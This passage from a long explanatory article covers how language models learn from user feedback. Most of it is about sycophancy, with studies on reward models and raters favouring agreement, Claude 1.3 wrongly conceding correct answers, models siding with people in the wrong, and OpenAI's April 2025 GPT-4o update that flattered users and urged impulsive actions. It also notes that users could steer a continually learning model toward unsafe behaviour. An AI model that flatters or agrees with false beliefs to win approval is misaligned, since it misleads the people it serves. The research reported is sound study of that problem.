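With inserted errors, even a bare "wrong" helped, by about 3 points for the large model and 10 for the small one.

But when Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint, it often chose the one written without the complaint. Don-Yehiya and colleagues then looked only at the real cases where the revision written with the complaint had fixed the problem and the other had not. Gemini chose the corrected answer in only 34% of these cases for the large model and 54% for the small one. With inserted errors, the figures were 55% and 81%.

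The researchers think the judge misses errors that a similar model can't find on its own. To test this, they had the large model judge the small model's revisions. It chose the corrected answer 88% of the time when the large model had been able to fix the error unaided, and 72% when it had needed the complaint. The judge also seems to favor polish. Revisions made without a complaint changed tone and formatting more often, and content less often, than those made with one. Liu and colleagues also used models as judges, so the same weakness may have affected their results.

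The evidence is strong for inserted errors, because people who checked a sample of Gemini's verdicts on whether a revision had fixed the problem mostly agreed with them (Cohen's kappa was 0.81, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). For real complaints, kappa was only 0.24, based on 63 examples, so many of the answers labeled as fixed may still have been wrong, and the judge may have been right to reject them. For the large model, the judge chose the revision made with the complaint in 34% of the cases where only that revision counted as fixed, and in 33% of all cases. This pattern would appear if the judge could not detect the corrections, but also if the labels were unreliable.

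The judge also had less information than the model that wrote the revision. If a complaint reveals something the original request left out, a judge shown only the request has no reason to prefer the answer that accounts for it.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised answers but did not train a model, so their results do not directly contradict those of Liu and colleagues. The most useful evidence on training is the 1.1-point rise in Qwen3-8B's IFEval score that Kleine Buening and colleagues report, because IFEval doesn't depend on a judge. Complaints clearly help a model fix the answer they refer to, but the lasting benefit from training on thousands of them looks modest so far.

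### Personal taste and general corrections

Don-Yehiya and colleagues filtered complaints from real users before their experiments because useful feedback from one person may not apply to others. In their example, someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, but the next person may want bacon. They had a model decide whether each complaint should apply to every user who asked the same question, and it kept 47.9%. A human reviewer judged 86% of a sample of these decisions correct. By this estimate, if a developer trained a shared model on every complaint, about half of the feedback would be personal or otherwise irrelevant.

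A single message can also mix the two. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, split each message into separate remarks and compare each remark with the original request. A remark is a "Fix" if every fully valid answer to the request would have to satisfy it. It is a "Spec" if only some valid answers would, and "Null" if it is unclear, conflicts with the request or asks for something else. Suppose the tenant wrote back:

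| Remark | Type | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| "I asked for a short email" | Fix | Changes its default behaviour |
| "Make it sound friendlier" | Spec | Changes its answers only where the remark seems to apply |
| "Now write to the electricity company" | Null | None |

The method trains two small add-ons to the same model. The first learns from Fix remarks, much as in Kleine Buening and colleagues' method, and writes an answer. The second reads the request and that answer, then leaves the answer unchanged or suggests a refinement of the kind it has learned from Spec remarks.

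This keeps the tenant's taste from shaping responses to other users, but the sorting depends on what her request implied. If she later wrote, "You should have told me to check my notice period", the remark might count as a Spec or a Null, because an email can be valid without mentioning her lease. But the reminder would help many tenants who send the same request.

A developer can still use taste to adapt answers to the person who has it. *UPSHIFT* uses a person's earlier conversations to steer the model's answers to that person, without changing the model's parameters. It assumes that feedback improves the next answer on average:

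E[R(new answer) − R(old answer) | the user gave feedback] > 0,

where R is how satisfied that user is with an answer to the original request. The assumption allows for some cases in which the model misunderstands the feedback or the user's goal changes.

### Silent users and private data

A method that learns from users' replies misses people who don't reply. Kleine Buening and colleagues started with 20,000 conversations and excluded the roughly 6,000 that had no follow-up. A tenant who got a perfect email and one who gave up in frustration would both be missing from the data, while a user who argued through ten replies could supply ten training examples. A developer could limit each user's share, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT's prompts, but this wouldn't add data from users who never replied.

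Developers can learn from how users read answers. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded the mouse movements of 59 paid workers as they read answers from language models, and used webcams to estimate where they were looking. In 695 comparisons of two answers, a reward model given only the text predicted the worker's preference 55% of the time. One that used the recordings reached 64%, partly because people tended to read further in answers they liked. The mouse data contributed more than the eye data, probably because people have to scroll through long answers.

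The 64% is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the most useful measurements using the same comparisons they tested on. Without that selection, accuracy was 61%. The workers also knew they would rate each answer, so they may have read more carefully than ordinary users do.

These workers had agreed to be recorded, but Chang and colleagues warn that the results might encourage companies to track people's mouse or eye movements without consent. Users know when they click a thumbs-down button, but few would expect a pause over a paragraph to become training data.

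Written feedback also raises privacy problems, since the details that make it informative are often personal. To explain why a draft is wrong, the tenant may have to mention her deposit or a quarrel with her landlord, who never agreed to have that information shared. Liu and colleagues warn that training on such conversations could leak private information and amplify biases. Removing personal details reduces the risk of leaks, but may also remove the explanation of what was wrong with the answer.

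Kleine Buening and colleagues call for transparency, consent and governance when developers collect this data. They also warn that if a model keeps learning from users, people could deliberately steer it towards unsafe behaviour, because their method can't tell a sincere reply from a malicious one.

Training on the user's own device would keep the conversations private. Kongsilp studied this option with models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, small enough for a phone or laptop. The test was a simulated shop where users could see what they had bought. With the best system for reading users' reactions, four of five models stayed close for two weeks to the performance of models trained on verified successes. By day 60, those four had fallen to the level of models that judged their own work.

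## When users' approval departs from their interests

Suppose the tenant writes, "I'm sure a month's notice is enough. Can you confirm that?" Her lease requires two months. She may well give a thumbs up to a reply that agrees with her, because she won't hear about the extra month's rent until later.

Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users when it should correct or question them. Agreement isn't a fault in itself, since users who are right need to be told so.

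### How a slight bias grows

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows mathematically how raters' slight preference for agreement can grow during training.

Suppose raters compare two answers to a user who is mistaken. One answer agrees with the user, the other corrects the mistake, and they are otherwise equally good. In 10 of every 100 comparisons, raters pick the agreeing answer because agreement is pleasant. In the other 90, they pick each answer half the time. The agreeing answer then wins 10 + 45 = 55 times, and a reward model that fits these choices scores it higher by log(0.55/0.45), or 0.20.

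PPO and DPO aim at the same ideal model, in which this gap multiplies the odds of the agreeing answer by exp(0.20/β), where β is the weight of the KL penalty. With β at 0.1, the factor is 7.4. If the SFT model agreed with the mistake 20% of the time, the ideal tuned model would do so 65% of the time. Other preferences give:

| Raters pick the agreeing answer | Reward gap | Model agrees after training |
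|---|---|---|
| 45% | −0.20 | 3% |
| 50% | 0 | 20% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 65% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 94% |

A slight preference for correction grows in the same way (top row). The result also depends on how often the SFT model agreed with the mistake to begin with. If that rate were 0.1%, the 55% preference would raise it to only 0.7%. Real training only approximates the ideal model, so the figures are more reliable for the direction of the effect than for its size.

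Raters can favour agreement in most kinds of comparison without making the model more sycophantic. Suppose they pick the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine kinds of comparison, but only 5% of the time in a tenth, where the mistake is obvious. The average gap in log-odds is then −0.11, and training that keeps the model close to its starting point would make it agree less often.

Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above a correction. They added a user's wrong guess to factual questions, had a model write 64 answers to each question that agreed with the guess and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common on those questions and rarer on the others. Although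 corrections scored higher on most questions, optimising for these scores would still reinforce users' mistakes on a large minority.

A developer could cancel the effect by subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with a false belief. In the 55% example, a penalty of 0.20 would keep the model at 20%. Shapira and colleagues proved that a penalty of the right size prevents an increase in sycophancy while changing the tuned model as little as possible, but they didn't train a model with it. Developers would also need a reliable way to recognise agreement with a false belief during training, which is difficult when users only hint at what they think.

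They suspect that the bias is stronger when people rate answers to their own prompts, because someone with a mistaken belief will find an answer that agrees with it more convincing. This would partly offset users' advantage over labelers, which is that users know what they meant. The tenant, for example, might prefer an answer that confirms her mistaken belief that a month is enough.

### What raters reward

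Sharma, Tong and colleagues had already linked sycophancy to human preferences in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They tested five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. A wrong guess from the user lowered accuracy by up to 27%, and GPT-4 was the least affected.

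The researchers then examined 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, and the researchers calculated how well each feature predicted people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors, though no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

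In another test, the reward model that Anthropic had used for Claude 2 scored persuasive answers that agreed with common misconceptions above bare corrections 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the error usually scored higher than the agreeing answers, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answers still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also chose the correction less reliably as the misconceptions got harder, even though they hadn't stated the misconceptions themselves.

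Reinforcement learning with this reward model increased some kinds of sycophancy, while using it to pick the best of several answers reduced others. The model was also somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contribute.

A newer study by researchers at Meta, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), separates agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid ones. The researchers used a language model to grade answers on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit agreement. They applied the scale to three sets of human comparisons, including votes from Chatbot Arena (now Arena).

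| Dataset | Judges | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to the site | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | People in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

People preferred the more agreeable answer somewhat more often, but in many of those cases the user was right. This weakens the simple explanation that raters like flattery. A model trained on such data could still learn to agree with users even when they are wrong, because if most users in the data are right, agreement usually earns a reward.

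The datasets differed most when users made invalid claims about morals or relationships. In those cases, the more agreeable answer led by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but trailed by 2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's voters judged answers to their own prompts and presumably cared more about the outcome than paid workers did, so the result fits Shapira and colleagues' suspicion. The support is weak because the datasets also differed in their prompts and models.

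Replacing people with model judges doesn't necessarily remove the bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading rubrics for 20 values they expected to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness and empathy. Their prompt didn't mention sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony still rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They trained copies of a small Llama model on each rubric and on one favouring the opposite value. Models trained on the first kind of rubric agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the second. The gap was small, but it went in the same direction for all 20 values, whereas it went in both directions for randomly chosen values.

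Sycophancy can also increase after training, when a model receives information about the user. The same researchers added a one-paragraph profile of an invented user before the user's message. Across 14 models, this raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone other than the user made little difference. Without any profile, the models agreed inappropriately 34% of the time when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14% when the user seemed open to it. The tenant may therefore get a more honest answer if she asks whether a month is enough than if she asks the model to confirm that it is.

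### What flattery does to the person who gets it

Flattering answers might do little harm if people discounted them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) tested whether people discount them.

They first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. The researchers also took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time.

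In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their lives with a model over eight rounds. One version of the model took their side and the other disapproved of their actions. People who talked to the agreeable version rated themselves 25% more in the right. They were also 10% less willing to apologise or take other steps to repair the relationship, a difference of about half a point on a seven-point scale.

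Across the experiments, which involved 2,405 people, participants also rated agreeable answers 9–15% higher in quality, trusted the agreeable model more and were about 13% more inclined to use it again. Some called it "objective" or "fair". A developer choosing between the two versions by user ratings would have released the agreeable one, even though it made people less willing to apologise.

The experiments had no neutral version, because participants tended to read neutral answers as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from the disapproving model making people doubt themselves, perhaps sometimes wrongly. The experiments mainly measured intentions that participants reported right after the conversation, and all the participants lived in the United States.

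### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model. It began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which measure things like whether an answer is correct, safe and in line with the Model Spec. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

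A made-up example shows how this can happen:

| | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Reward from users' ratings | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Total with 25% of the weight on ratings | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Total with 50% of the weight on ratings | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Neither reward changes between the last two rows, but the model would learn to flatter in the last one. A developer who tests one small change at a time may see the honest answer win in every test and discover the problem only after combining the changes.

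Before releasing the new version of GPT-4o, OpenAI ran its usual tests of abilities such as mathematics, coding and chat, and the results generally looked good. The small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test also seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but none of its release tests measured it. The company hadn't specifically asked the testers to look for it either, and some of them were more concerned about the change in tone.

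OpenAI therefore had to choose between good test results and a few people's unease. It released the update because users had responded well to it, and later called this "the wrong call". Even with more users, the A/B test was unlikely to reveal the fault, because it measured whether users liked the answers and the new reward also encouraged answers that users liked.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

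In OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose between several default personalities. The longer account adds changes to the release process:

- Tests for sycophancy become part of the process.
- Problems with behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can block a release even if A/B tests look good.
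- Hands-on testing counts for more in the final decision.
- Some updates go first to users who volunteer to test them.
- OpenAI announces even subtle updates and explains their known limitations.

OpenAI still saw value in users' ratings. It pointed out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, which fits the earlier finding that complaints make better training data than praise.

### GPT-5 and the demand for warmth

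OpenAI later faced the opposite complaint. When it released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it described the model as less sycophantic and removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT without notice. Fortune (2025) reported that users complained the new model felt colder and harsher.

Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, in which a user wrote that GPT-4o "wasn't just a tool for me" and credited it with helping them through anxiety and depression. Other users had more practical complaints. Some had built their work around an older model, and some suspected that ChatGPT was now sending their requests to cheaper models.

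OpenAI reversed course within days. The blogger Simon Willison (2025) reports that all paying users could choose GPT-4o again by 12 August. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI tweaks GPT-5 to make it ‘warmer and less annoying’* (2025) reports that Altman admitted it had been a mistake to suddenly remove models people relied on, and that he promised a warmer GPT-5 and more control over its personality.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. According to ITPro, the company said that users had preferred the model's conversational style and warmth, and that their feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The Decoder reports that by then only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on a given day. This figure understates demand, because only paying subscribers could use the model after OpenAI brought it back. Some users protested again, partly because they found the newer model cold (Quiroz-Gutierrez,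 2026).

OpenAI has kept adjusting the style of its default model. It introduced GPT-5.5 Instant on 5 May 2026 with a more natural tone and fewer needless emojis. A few weeks later, it made the model's answers easier to read, with fewer that were long or full of bullet points. In late June, according to the technology site 9to5Mac, it said the model was now "much more fun to talk to".

The June update also concerned users' needs more directly. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI is making GPT-5.5 Instant 'more fun' to talk to*, reports that the model had become better at understanding the goal behind a question and at meeting several requirements at once. OpenAI also said that the model would adapt when a user pushed back, instead of repeating itself as it had tended to do. Adapting helps when the user is right, but if the tenant pushes back on a correct warning about her notice period, the model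 should explain the warning differently without withdrawing it. A user who enjoys the conversation may not notice whether the model has explained the warning or withdrawn it.

### Warmth or approval

The people who asked for GPT-4o back probably wanted different things. Some may have been dealing with a difficult problem and wanted a kind tone, which can help a person take in bad news. Others may have wanted a model that told them they were right. Both groups would give GPT-4o a thumbs up and GPT-5 a thumbs down, so a developer who sees only the ratings can't tell how many users are in each group.

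A developer can learn more by varying the tone and the verdict separately. Cheng and colleagues did this in an experiment in which 804 people imagined being in a conflict and read one reply. The reply either took their side or disapproved, in a tone that was either warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. Taking their side made people feel more in the right and rate the reply's quality higher. The warm tone had no significant effect on either. In this setting, people rewarded approval more than warmth. But they read only one reply, about someone else's conflict, so the result doesn't rule out that warmth matters a great deal to someone who has talked to a model every day for months.

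The experiment also suggests that a model could be warm without misleading people, though training can make the two hard to separate. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the answers in 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer while keeping their content, then fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, on the new versions.

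On questions about facts, medicine and conspiracy theories, the warmer models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average than the original models'. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. Scores on general tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, except for one small model's, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the problem. Two models that the researchers trained to sound cold did about as well as the originals or better, so fine-tuning in general wasn't the cause.

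Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people often soften difficult truths to protect a relationship. A model that has learned from human writing may associate a warm tone with softening the truth, even if no training example contains a false statement. But they trained for warmth alone, and a developer could reward warmth and accuracy together, so their results don't prove that warmth always reduces accuracy.

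### Choice and long-term interest

Developers disagree with some of their users, and to some extent with each other, about whether a model should give people what they choose or what will benefit them over time.

One argument for letting users choose their model is that they know their own lives, while a developer sees a few messages at most. The Reddit user who said GPT-4o helped may have been right. Companies also have their own interests and might, for example, call a cheaper model healthier for users. Platformer argues that AI companies should give users control over the models they use, or at least tell them which model is answering, and should give several months' notice before removing a model.

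A model trained to win people's approval may exploit their weaknesses. Platformer summarises a *New York Times* analysis of 300 hours of conversation between ChatGPT and a man who briefly believed he had found a mathematical formula that could take down the internet. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat thought the man appeared to be having a manic episode. His wish to keep talking was poor evidence that the conversation was good for him.

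The other position is that a model should serve the interests a person would recognise on reflection. OpenAI wrote in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published three days before GPT-5, that it was improving how it measures long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". Cheng and colleagues go further, arguing that market forces are unlikely to curb sycophancy, because it attracts users, and that regulators could require companies to test for it before release.

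Putting users' long-term interests ahead of their approval risks paternalism, because somebody has to decide what those interests are, and a developer may mistake its own values for them. A lonely person may reasonably want comfort before advice. Someone who wants harsh criticism of a novel may be annoyed by a model that tries to protect their feelings.

The two positions often agree when the user's goal is clear. The tenant wants to move out without losing money. Correcting her about the notice period serves that goal, and she can still ignore the correction. The positions conflict more when the goal is in doubt. If someone asks whether to break up with a boyfriend, OpenAI wants ChatGPT to ask questions and weigh pros and cons but not give an answer. This avoids making the decision for them, but an adult who asked for a direct opinion doesn't get one.

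### Settings, tests and outcomes

Letting users set the model's style is the least paternalistic remedy. According to TechRound, GPT-5 came with four optional personalities: Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd. Users can now also adjust qualities such as warmth directly. These settings work well for differences in taste, but making a model warmer can also make it less accurate. When Ibrahim and colleagues made two models warmer through the system prompt alone, errors rose, though less consistently than after fine-tuning. The increase was up to 14 points when users stated false beliefs. Developers who offer a warmth setting would therefore need to check accuracy at each level.

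Pre-release tests are easiest to build for factual questions, where the developer knows whether the user is right. They need to include both users who are right and users who are wrong, because otherwise a model that contradicted everyone would get a perfect score. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader accounts for this, and it agreed with the majority of three human judges on 92% of 299 examples. Advice about a quarrel is harder to judge, because the model is given only one side's account.

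Measuring outcomes comes closest to measuring what users need, but the measures in use can mislead. OpenAI says it cares more about whether people have done what they came to do than about how long they spend in ChatGPT, and it has added reminders to take a break during long sessions. It also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. But participants in Cheng and colleagues' study were more inclined to return to the model that flattered them, so people may return often either because they got good advice or because they enjoyed hearing they were right.

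A developer could instead ask users about an answer several weeks later. By then, the tenant would know whether she had paid an extra month's rent, and someone who had quarrelled with a friend would know whether they were speaking again. Such surveys would be slow and would miss people who don't reply. They would also work less well for the quarrel than for the rent, since a user who never apologised may still believe, partly because of the model's answer, that there was nothing to apologise for.
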